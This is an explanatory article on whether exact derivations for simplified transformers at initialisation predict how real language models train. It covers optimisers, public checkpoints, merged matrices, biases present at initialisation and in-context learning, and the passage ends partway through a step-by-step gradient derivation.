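# Can theoretical analyses of tiny transformers at initialisation predict how large language models train?

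## How language models are trained, and how a prediction about training can be tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer's predictions depend on numbers called weights, of which the smallest models have millions and some of the largest have over a trillion. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time to improve the predictions.

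Engineers know this procedure in full detail, since they wrote it, but they mostly can't predict what the weights will end up computing or when in training a given ability will appear. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, attributes this partly to the huge number of parameters and possible sentences, which makes the mathematics of learning very hard to follow.

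Some theorists study a transformer with only one or two layers and some of its parts removed. They start its weights at or near zero and derive mathematically what the first steps of training do. The results can be exact, but they apply to simplified models that nobody uses in practice. Whether they also describe ordinary language models learning from real text has to be tested empirically, which is difficult because few developers publish records of the first steps of a large training run.

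### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in that vocabulary. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia, a family of open models, for research on training. The embedding vectors have 512 entries in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 5,120 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

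Each position in the text now has its own vector, the embedding. The residual stream is this embedding plus everything the network's layers have added to it so far. Each layer contains two kinds of block that read from the stream and add their output to it.

Attention blocks carry information from one position to another. Each consists of several heads working in parallel (8 per layer in the smallest Pythia model above, 40 in the largest), and each head has four matrices. Write $x_i$ for the vector that the head reads at position $i$. The query matrix turns it into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and the key matrix turns every vector up to that point into a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. A large dot product between query and key gives position $j$ a large weight:

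$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The head then adds $W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_V x_j$ to the residual stream, where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $W_O$ the output matrix. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the stream. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are close to zero, every dot product is also close to zero, and the head roughly averages over all the tokens so far. Many of the derivations start from this case.

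Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. They multiply that position's vector by a matrix to make it longer, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiply by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. In most models, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before each block, so that the numbers don't become too large or too small over dozens of layers.

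The last component is the unembedding, or readout, a matrix with one row $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector $h$ with that row is the token's logit, $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all gives the probabilities.

### What a training step does

Training needs a number that says how bad a prediction was. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 3,000 words pays ln 3000, about 8.0 nats, at every word. Pythia's readout has roughly 50,000 rows, so there an even guess costs about 10.8. An untrained model with small random weights gives nearly even probabilities, and its loss starts close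 to this value. (Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone: an even guess over 3,000 words has a perplexity of 3,000.)

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its gradient, and the learning rate scales that distance. In the readout, the gradient for row $w_v$ is $(p_v - 1)h$ if $v$ was the correct token and $p_v h$ if it wasn't. Each step therefore moves the correct token's row in the direction of $h$ and every other row in the opposite direction. At initialisation every $p_v$ is about one over the vocabulary size, so a theorist knows the size of these movements before training begins. After a few thousand steps a theorist would have to measure them, which is why theories of this type concentrate on the start of training.

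In practice, each training step averages the gradient over a batch of text. Each Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. That is about 2.1 million tokens per batch and 300 billion in total.

Language models rarely learn by plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ for the gradient and $s$ for its square. With weight decay, in its common form, the update is

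$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \epsilon} + \lambda w \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ the decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Dividing by $\sqrt{s}$ has a large effect early on. At the very first step, with the standard corrections, the ratio is close to plus or minus one for nearly every weight, so a weight with a minute gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. Under plain gradient descent it would hardly move at all.

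Most runs also have a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its full value. The warmup lasts 2,000 steps for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models.

Engineers draw a model's initial weights at random because two identical units would receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training. They keep the values small, and how small they are affects training considerably. Theorists often set all the weights, or all those of a chosen kind, to exactly zero, which lets them work out the first training steps by hand.

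### Four strengths of prediction

A theory can predict training at several levels of detail. The weakest prediction is that something will happen, such as the loss stalling at some stage or a certain kind of attention head forming. A stronger prediction also gives the order of events, for example that the model learns word frequencies before word pairs. This is stronger because both events could happen in the opposite order. A still stronger prediction says when an event will happen, in steps or tokens. A few theories predict the weights themselves, giving a formula for the entries of a matrix after a given number of steps, which can be compared with the real matrix entry by entry. A correct formula for all the weights would also determine which events happen, in what order and when, for as long as it stayed accurate.

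A formula can also predict training well without being derived from theory. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives a formula that predicts when induction heads form, measured in training updates. When a token repeats, these heads promote whatever followed it earlier in the text. The formula needs only the batch size and the context length, and its predictions correlate with the observed timings at 0.986. But its exponents come from a regression on finished training runs, so its accuracy does not support any particular calculation about tiny transformers, though it would support a theory that derived those exponents.

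It is also hard to measure when a model acquires an ability. Researchers usually date an ability by watching for the correct token in the model's output, but that output depends on the readout, which is itself still being trained. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the vector that Pythia-1B produces at step 1,000 for the words "The keys to the cabinet". The readout from that step ranks "is" above "are", while the finished model's readout, applied to the same vector, ranks "are" above "is". The vector therefore already contained the information about number, although the early readout didn't express it.

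He and colleagues then trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate closed the gap sooner and barely changed the final loss. Timing measured from outputs may therefore partly reflect an optimiser setting, and a theory could be right about attention matrices and still look late. It seems fairer to test such a theory on the matrices directly, where someone has saved them.

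### Where the tests take place

The evidence comes at four levels, and a result at one of them doesn't automatically carry to the next.

- The simplified transformer itself. Researchers train the same reduced network that they analysed. Agreement shows that the algebra and its approximations are sound, and says little about anything else.
- A small ordinary transformer. It has all the usual parts, and because the researchers train it themselves they can save any step they like, or rerun it with one thing changed. The 31-million-parameter models of He and colleagues belong here.
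- An open model with public checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from points along the way. Someone else trained it, at a realistic size and on realistic data. Outsiders can examine only what the developer chose to save, and rerunning it usually costs too much.
- A deployed model, of the kind that people actually use.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) shows how much researchers can learn from the middle two. They trained 18 models of 130 to 169 million parameters for 4,000 steps each, saving 73 checkpoints per run. They analysed these together with public checkpoints of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

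An open model can be used to test theories of early training only if its saved checkpoints start early enough. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work that found induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion training tokens, which is about step 31 to step 1,430 on Pythia's schedule. Pythia has checkpoints at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step, so six of them fall inside that range. The Allen Institute's original OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By the first of those, the model had trained on about 4 billion tokens, and induction heads had probably already formed.

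One might expect newer releases to have fixed this. By and large they haven't.

| Models | Parameters | Earliest checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 14M to 12B | steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 … 512, 1,000 |
| Open-GPT2 (2021) | 117M and 345M | steps 0, 10, 20, 40, 80, 100 |
| OLMo (2024) | 7B | step 1,000 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7B | steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900, 1,000 |
| OLMo-2 1B, early-training release | 1B | steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 |
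| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B and 32B | step 0, then nothing before 1,000 |

He and colleagues searched the public checkpoint suites for early coverage and rejected most of them. SmolLM3, from 2025, has checkpoints every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000, by which point the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on some 8.4 billion tokens, going by the token counts in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a special early-training release of the smallest OLMo-2 model. This release contains 37 checkpoints, but they are 1,000 steps apart, so the first one after initialisation comes at around 2 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 has the best early coverage of the newer models, with five checkpoints before step 1,000.

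Among these suites, only Pythia has both models above a billion parameters and checkpoints from the first hundred steps. Aoyama and colleagues called it the only available family with early enough checkpoints, which is a little too strong given Open-GPT2 and the partial coverage of OLMo-2. In practice, the largest model available for a public test of predictions about those early steps has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Even Pythia's checkpoints are sparse in places. Its readout reorganises between about step 512 and step 1,600, according to He and colleagues, but only two public checkpoints fall in that range.

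### What the developers of deployed models disclose

Until late 2026, the companies behind the most widely used models published almost nothing about their models' loss in training. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported a log-perplexity (another name for cross-entropy loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the evaluation group METR, the data cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code and plotted against release date.

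So each model contributes one point. The disclosure does not show how the loss fell within any single run, including over the first thousand steps, so it cannot be used to test a theory of early training.

Other companies have since published similar figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published what he calls Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which covers successive models over the years, and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set. The blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft's statement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft could make the comparison because its model uses OpenAI's tokeniser. Loss is an average per token, so the figures aren't comparable when companies cut text into tokens of different lengths.

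The Olmo 3 report, by contrast, plots the loss and the size of the gradient over the whole of pretraining for both of its models. OpenAI's text includes nothing comparable. The companies presumably have such curves, and perhaps early checkpoints too, but outsiders can't use them to test predictions. When a developer publishes the finished weights of a deployed model, researchers can look for effects of training, such as a tendency to put most attention on the first token, but they can't tell from those weights when the tendency arose or what came before it.

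## What simplified derivations leave out

Theorists simplify transformers because each matrix's gradient depends on all the others, which soon makes the algebra unmanageable. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) sort the usual simplifications into three groups: invented languages, architectures with missing components, and training procedures not used in practice. They doubt that such results carry over to real models. Their own analysis uses real text, several layers and positional encodings, but it too omits feed-forward blocks, merges matrices that real models keep separate, and assumes plain gradient descent.

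| Simplification | What it makes solvable | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero initialisation | The first steps, because most terms of the gradient vanish | Differences between heads, and any preferences of the untrained model |
| Merged query-key matrix | Attention scores, now linear in the weights | The pull towards low-rank attention |
| Value matrix missing, or merged with the output matrix | The head's output, with one unknown matrix fewer | Learning what to copy, and some generalisation |
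| Tied or frozen parameters | The whole run, reduced to a few equations | Any solution that needs the fixed weights to move |
| Layers trained one after another | Each stage, as a one-layer problem | Feedback between layers, and the order of learning as a prediction |
| Linear attention (no softmax) | Averages over random inputs, because the output is a polynomial in the weights | Competition between positions for a fixed total of attention |
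| No feed-forward blocks or normalisation | Signals through many layers, as matrix products and averages | Most of the network's nonlinearity |
| Infinite data | Gradients, as exact expectations | Memorisation, overfitting and noise between batches |
| Plain gradient descent | Weight changes, which are proportional to the gradient | Adam's enlargement of small gradients |
| Synthetic text | The data's statistics, which the theorist chose | The uneven frequencies and mixed sources of real text |

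Most derivations combine several of these simplifications. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses linear attention, merges the query and key matrices and sets the value matrix to the identity, which leaves a single matrix to solve for. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a milder simplification. It starts only some blocks of each matrix at zero, those that would mix a problem's inputs with its labels, which makes the attention formula much shorter.

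Training the layers in turn makes a derivation less useful for predicting the order of events, because the theorist has chosen that order. A derivation that trains several matrices together can predict it. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) starts the query-key, value and feed-forward matrices at zero and assumes unlimited data. The feed-forward matrix learns first, picking up an association with a noise token, and the value matrix follows. The query-key matrix changes only by an amount of order $1/N^2$, for a vocabulary of about $N$ tokens, so attention stays almost uniform.

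### Why heads that start at zero stay identical

Take one attention layer with several heads. Let $\bar{x}_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij}^h x_j$ be the average that head $h$ forms at position $i$, using its attention weights. The head adds $W_O^h W_V^h \bar{x}_i^h$ to the residual stream. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that position, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O^h} = \sum_i g_i \, (W_V^h \bar{x}_i^h)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V^h} = (W_O^h)^\top \sum_i g_i \, (\bar{x}_i^h)^\top .$$

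The vector $g_i$ is the same for every head, because the model adds the heads' outputs before any later layer uses them. Two heads with equal weights have equal attention, and therefore equal $\bar{x}_i^h$. They receive the same gradients and stay equal after every update, so they can never learn different functions. The same is true with Adam, because its running averages depend only on the gradients.

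If all the matrices start at exactly zero, the heads never change. Each gradient above contains the other matrix as a factor, so both gradients are zero, and the query and key matrices stay at zero for the same reason. The gradient of a merged output-value matrix is $\sum_i g_i (\bar{x}_i^h)^\top$, which has no such factor, so the matrix can become nonzero as soon as the readout is nonzero. This is a practical reason to use merged matrices with a zero start.

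A toy model shows how a random start affects training. It has two heads, A and B, each with one value weight and one output weight, and its output is the sum of the two heads' products. Gradient descent with a small learning rate trains the output toward 1, using squared error as the loss. If the two weights within each head start equal, each step multiplies all four weights by the same factor. So if A's weights start at 0.1 and B's at 0.02, their 5:1 ratio lasts throughout training, and A ends up supplying 25/26 of the output.

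| Weights at the start | Update | A's share of the final output |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | gradient descent or Adam | none, the model never learns |
| All 0.1 | gradient descent | 50% |
| 0.1 in A, 0.02 in B | gradient descent | 96% |
| 0.1 in A, 0.02 in B | steps of equal size for every weight | 56% |
| One merged weight per head, 0.01 in A and 0.0004 in B | gradient descent | 50% |

The fourth row crudely approximates Adam's first step. In the last row, the merged weights start at the same products as in the two rows above. So merging the weights or changing the optimiser can largely erase a difference that random initialisation created. The percentages won't carry over to real heads, which have thousands of weights and many patterns to learn, but equal weights produce an exact tie at any size.

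Im and colleagues' formulas for the first gradient steps also give every layer the same leading term (the largest part of the early change), whether the weights start at zero or at sufficiently small random values. Differences between layers develop only later in training.

The size of the initial weights also affects how a network learns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the researchers scale the network's output down, its weights grow a lot and line up with the three target directions, which theorists call the rich regime. When they scale the output up, the loss falls although the weights hardly move, which is called the lazy regime. Shrinking the initial weights also pushes a network towards the rich regime, so a derivation that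 assumes they are near zero may be of little use for understanding a model whose initial weights are large.

### What merged matrices change

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, $W_Q^\top W_K$. Theorists routinely replace this product with a single matrix, which can represent the same scores but trains differently.

Merging the query and key matrices into one weight changes the effect of weight decay. Suppose that each matrix is a single number and the head uses the product $w = qk$. Decay on $q$ and $k$ adds a penalty of $(q^2 + k^2)/2$. For a given $w$, this penalty is smallest when $q$ and $k$ are equal in size, where it equals $|w|$. Decay on the merged weight instead adds a penalty of $w^2/2$.

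For full matrices, $|w|$ becomes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, the strengths of the separate directions in which a matrix acts. The square $w^2$ becomes the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of their squares. A matrix with one singular value of 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one with four of 0.5, but their nuclear norms are 1 and 2. Separate matrices therefore favour low-rank solutions, meaning those with few directions. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves the correspondence for any point where training comes to rest. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) derives the same preference for one layer trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no explicit penalty.

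According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), the substitution is harmless for the weights when the query vectors have many more dimensions than the embedding. In practice they have far fewer, with an eighth as many in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and a fortieth as many in the largest.

How much merging matters depends partly on the data. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares linear attention with merged and separate matrices on regression problems with $D$-dimensional inputs. With fewer than about $D^2$ training problems, the separate version ends with lower error on new problems. With more, the two versions reach similar solutions, which the paper uses to justify merging. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) also reports lower test error for the separate version, because it exploits the low rank of the target. A theorist who assumes infinite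 data may therefore overlook the higher error that merging causes when data is limited.

A simplified model can follow a different training trajectory from the full model even when both reach the same end point. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) uses a merged weight matrix, although it cites a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which merged and separate weights took markedly different trajectories. The loss fell in abrupt drops with merged weights and went through a series of stages with separate ones. How fast the parts learn relative to each other also matters. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026), a higher learning rate for the query-key matrices than for the output-value matrices produced sharper attention, even when prediction quality stayed similar.

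Merging the output and value matrices can remove an ability from the model. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained a one-layer, one-head model on invented people. The model saw every person's city but only some people's language, and the city always determined the language. The model could infer the missing languages when the matrices were separate, but not when they were merged.

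The merged matrix works like a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person. If a person's language is missing from the training data, the data gives no basis for choosing one language over another in that person's column. A low-rank solution fills the gap by reusing the pattern from other people in the same city, but keeping the Frobenius norm small does not encourage this reuse.

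Large models can draw this kind of inference. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five of them, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and gave the language for only 20% of the people. When the pairs of city and language were real, the correct language had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13 among ten candidates, where 0 is the top. The models also learned invented links, such as one from a person's sport to their music, though less reliably. These tests show that a theorist who merged the matrices would have wrongly declared the task impossible for a one-layer model, but they don't establish that separate matrices are what let models of this size draw the inference. Huang and colleagues, who themselves merged the query and key matrices, ask other theorists to check whether merging suits the task.

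### Preferences that exist before training

A randomly initialised model gives different tokens different logits, whereas a model whose weights are all zero gives every token the same logit. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained models and recorded which token had the highest logit. In a small GPT-2-style model with a vocabulary of about 50,000, the token that most often ranked first did so 58.5 times as often as the most common token appeared in a uniform random draw of the same size. In a 1.2-billion-parameter version, a single token ranked first for up to 10.20% of 10,000 sequences. Changing the random seed changed which token ranked first most often.

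These figures count how often a token wins, however narrowly, so they are compatible with an untrained model's nearly even probabilities.

Li and colleagues call the effect robust across architectures, but its size varies enormously in their results. A small Llama-style model predicted its most common token for only six to nine sequences in 10,000. With uniform guessing, the most common token would typically appear four or five times. The strong version of the claim holds for GPT-2-style models.

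The feed-forward blocks are the main cause. Many of them use a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so any two output vectors point partly the same way. For random inputs to a stripped-down block, Li and colleagues prove that the expected cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is $1/\pi$, about 0.32, after one layer. It approaches 1 with depth. Attention strengthens the effect because averaging cancels the differences between vectors and keeps what they share. One averaging step over 128 tokens raised the similarity from 0.31 to 0.98, whereas a second feed-forward block raised it only to 0.49.

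Twelve layers of attention alone gave a similarity of about 0.0001 and no favourite tokens, so an attention-only derivation cannot reproduce this bias, whatever its initial weights. Li and colleagues' own proofs treat attention as a uniform average, but that simplification is accurate at least at initialisation, since untrained attention layers closely followed the resulting curves.

A little of the initial bias remains after training. Li and colleagues trained a model on a web-text corpus of about 10 billion tokens and examined the 50 entries of its final hidden vector that were most biased at the start. These entries correlated only weakly with the untrained model at every checkpoint, but the correlation was consistently higher than for a model from another seed, though the two sets of results overlapped somewhat.

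A statistical test built on this signal could match small trained models to their own initial weights. For four seeds, the p-values for correct matches ranged from $4 \times 10^{-10}$ to 0.003, while those for mismatched pairs stayed above the threshold of 0.01. The test also matched Llama-2-7B to models fine-tuned from it, which shows that fine-tuning preserves a model's fingerprint but not whether the initial randomness survives pretraining at that size. A theory that ignores random initialisation therefore misses a real effect, though so far the only trace of it found after training is a weak correlation.

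### Linear transformers that train like full ones

Researchers knew by 2023 that Adam trains transformers far better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches). The difference was marginal for image networks. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest model that behaves as transformers do. They settled on three layers of linear attention with no feed-forward blocks and a merged query-key matrix. The model received 20 solved examples of a random linear regression problem in five dimensions and had to solve one more.

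Adam beat SGD in the linear model too. The gradient noise was heavy-tailed (very large deviations were common), as other researchers had found in full transformers. Ahn and colleagues also measured how much the loss's curvature varied by direction, using the ratio of the largest curvature to the median. At step 750, this ratio was 1.65 to 3.54 times as large under SGD as under Adam in published measurements on three layers of a full transformer. In three versions of the linear model it was 1.76 to 9.57 times as large, though the standard deviation of the highest figure was larger than the figure itself.

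The small model also allowed experiments that would be hard to interpret on real text. More heavy-tailed regression data produced more heavy-tailed gradient noise but barely changed Adam's relative advantage, which counts against the theory that heavy-tailed noise explains that advantage. Going from two layers to eight did increase it.

Ahn and colleagues showed that the same phenomena occur in the linear model and in full transformers, which is the weakest kind of prediction. They didn't derive the phenomena from the linear model's equations or predict any number for a full transformer. In their setting, using separate query and key matrices gave a largely similar loss curve, but replacing linear attention with softmax attention made learning much slower. They cautioned that regression may not capture the relevant features of language.

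Later theorists have relied on the result more heavily than that. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites it as a reason to study linear attention and describes the linear model as simplified but representative. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* says more cautiously that the result suggests theories of linear attention may generalise. Simon and colleagues still list the original puzzle, Adam's advantage over SGD in large language models, among their open questions.

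### Gradient descent as an account of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that the model does this by running gradient descent internally. They wrote down weights that make one linear attention layer carry out one gradient step on a small regression model, with the prompt's examples as training data. The query and key matrices copy the inputs and ignore the labels, while the value matrix computes the errors. They also trained attention-only transformers on regression problems of this kind, and the trained weights matched the ones they had written down.

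Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that this concerns models trained specifically to solve regression problems from a prompt. Language models acquire the ability while training on ordinary text. So the researchers looked for signs of the construction in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta.

At LLaMA's size, the construction requires query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. Shen and colleagues found that the real matrices were far less sparse, even when they counted very small entries as zeros. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and the weights with them, fills the matrices with nonzero entries without changing what a linear attention layer computes. A stronger objection is that the construction divides by the number of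 examples in the prompt. That number is built into fixed weights, and nobody has explained how a model could adjust it from one prompt to the next.

The behavioural tests don't depend on coordinates. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. But LLaMA's answers changed when Shen and colleagues shuffled eight examples in the prompt, and they changed more than when the same examples were shuffled for fine-tuning with SGD or Adam, which are also sensitive to order. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. On four standard classification tasks, fine-tuning gave accuracies of 0.36 to 0.49 with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 0.65 to 0.75.

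These tests are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning equals fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' version, in which the model updates a small regression model hidden inside it. Shen and colleagues couldn't search every subset of the weights for this smaller model, so they tried the value matrices of single layers. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

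Later work on the idea makes fewer simplifications. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) replaces linear attention with softmax attention and regression with classification, and proposes that transformers may learn to classify by a kernel version of gradient descent. This architecture is closer to those used in practice, but a test on pretrained language models would still have to address the difference in training data that Shen and colleagues identified.

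### The case for solvable models

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 theorists, defend the study of simplified networks. They expect a theory of deep learning to resemble a branch of physics, and they compare these networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. Physicists can solve both exactly, and they learned from the solutions what to look for in systems they can't solve.

Two kinds of simplified network have been the most useful so far. A deep linear network has no nonlinear functions, so its output is a product of matrices applied to the input. Because the matrices multiply each other, its training is still nonlinear, and it learns the strongest correlations in the data before the weaker ones. A linearised network keeps the nonlinear functions but includes only the first-order effect of weight changes. Training then reduces to a form of linear regression, so theorists can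 predict the test error. Simon and colleagues concede that linearised networks don't learn new internal features and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Some solvable models, including some of attention, are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but each covers only part of the problem.

They reply to five objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

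Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory is far off, but they point to partial theories that engineers already use. Their examples include scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, and muP, a set of rules for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones. muP is the better example because theorists derived it. Scaling laws are curves fitted to finished training runs, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict their exponents.

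Gan and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that large models show phenomena absent from small ones, including hallucination, in-context learning and sudden improvements in reasoning during training. If so, studying a tiny transformer would not reveal them. In-context learning is an awkward example, since one-layer models learn regression from a prompt when researchers train them to. But Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this may differ from in-context learning in large models. They accept that studying in-context learning will require simpler settings, but ask theorists to keep those settings analogous to real models.

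Some critics say that a theory of weights is too fine-grained to describe a model's high-level behaviour, which they think is what matters. Simon and colleagues answer that networks, like living things, need to be studied at several levels, with a physics, a biology and a psychology. Other critics expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that people will probably remain involved in the breakthroughs, and that overseeing AI safely requires a theory people can understand. The second of these points is a forecast about AI progress and could soon be out of date.

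The remaining objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues say it needs both, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Gan and colleagues explain that this is hard for language because classical learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and web text, a mixture of many sources, doesn't fit this assumption. A derivation for synthetic text avoids the problem because researchers choose the distribution in advance. To apply the derivation to a real model, they have to find out which statistics of the text affect the weights.

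## The first gradient steps: how word-pair statistics enter the weights

The simplest word-pair statistic is the bigram table, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the current one. A model can use this table without attention, because the prediction depends only on the current token.

### A transformer with no layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out to reverse-engineer transformers, starting with the smallest possible one, which has no layers. It embeds the current token using the matrix $W_E$ and applies the readout matrix $W_U$ directly, so the logits for the next token are one column of the product $W_U W_E$. The model cannot use earlier tokens, so it can do no better than a perfect bigram table. It would match one if the entry of $W_U W_E$ for each pair of tokens equalled $\ln P(j \mid i)$, the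 log-probability that token $j$ follows token $i$.

In practice it can only come close, because the rank of $W_U W_E$ is at most the number of entries in an embedding vector. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 512 entries per vector, while its vocabulary has about 2.5 billion possible pairs.

The same product appears in every larger transformer. The residual stream is a sum, so the logits are too, and one of their terms is the current token's embedding multiplied directly by the readout. Elhage and colleagues call this term the direct path. In a larger model, the other terms also help predict the next token, so the direct path doesn't need to hold the whole bigram table. It often covers pairs that general grammar rules don't explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

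### What one gradient step stores

The log-probabilities are where a model with no layers would end up after long training. For the start of training, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, worked out what a single gradient step adds to a matrix. They took a trainable matrix $W$ between a fixed embedding $e_i$ for each token and a fixed readout row $w_j$, so that the logit for $j$ after $i$ is $w_j \cdot W e_i$. If $W$ starts at zero, the model gives each of the $N$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/N$, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ produces

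$$W = \eta \sum_{i,j} P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{N}\right) w_j e_i^\top .$$

The outer product $w_j e_i^\top$ stores the pair of tokens $i$ and $j$. Multiplying it by $e_i$ gives a multiple of $w_j$, and multiplying it by a vector perpendicular to $e_i$ gives zero. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a sum of these outer products can store many pairs with little interference. Bietti and colleagues call such a sum an associative memory. After one gradient step, the weight matrix has a coefficient for every pair of tokens, which is positive if $j$ follows $i$ more often than it would if every token were equally likely to come next.

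A single gradient step can also filter out noise. In one example from Bietti and colleagues, the input is a token's embedding plus the embedding of a random position, and the task is to identify the token. After one step on unlimited data, the correct token's score is about $\eta/N$ and the errors are of order $1/N^2$, so the position barely affects the classifier's output. They call this step highly idealised.

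### Three steps from zero

Im and colleagues extend the calculation to an attention-only transformer whose matrices are all trained together on real text. Their model represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's own position and zeros elsewhere, so every matrix is $N$ by $N$. The matrices are the readout $U$ (which they call the output matrix), the merged value-output matrix $V$ and the merged query-key matrix $A$, and all three start at zero.

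At each position, let $x$ be the current token's one-hot vector, written as a row, and $\bar{x}$ the attention-weighted average of the tokens so far. Let $r$ be the prediction error, which is the one-hot vector of the correct next token minus the model's probabilities. With angle brackets for an average over all positions in the training text, the gradients for one layer are

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = \langle (x + \bar{x}V)^\top r \rangle, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = \langle \bar{x}^\top r \, U^\top \rangle .$$

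The gradient for $A$ contains the product $r\,U^\top V^\top$, which has both other matrices as factors. Changing where a head attends affects the loss only if the value matrix and the readout turn the attended tokens into logits. The order of learning follows from these factors.

1. At the first step, $U$ and $V$ are zero, so $V$ and $A$ have zero gradients and only the readout moves. It becomes $\eta B$, where $B$ is a table of bigram statistics.
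2. At the second step, $U$ is $\eta B$. The gradient for $V$ is therefore of order $\eta$, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives a change of order $\eta^2$. The gradient for $A$ still contains $V$, which is zero when the step begins.
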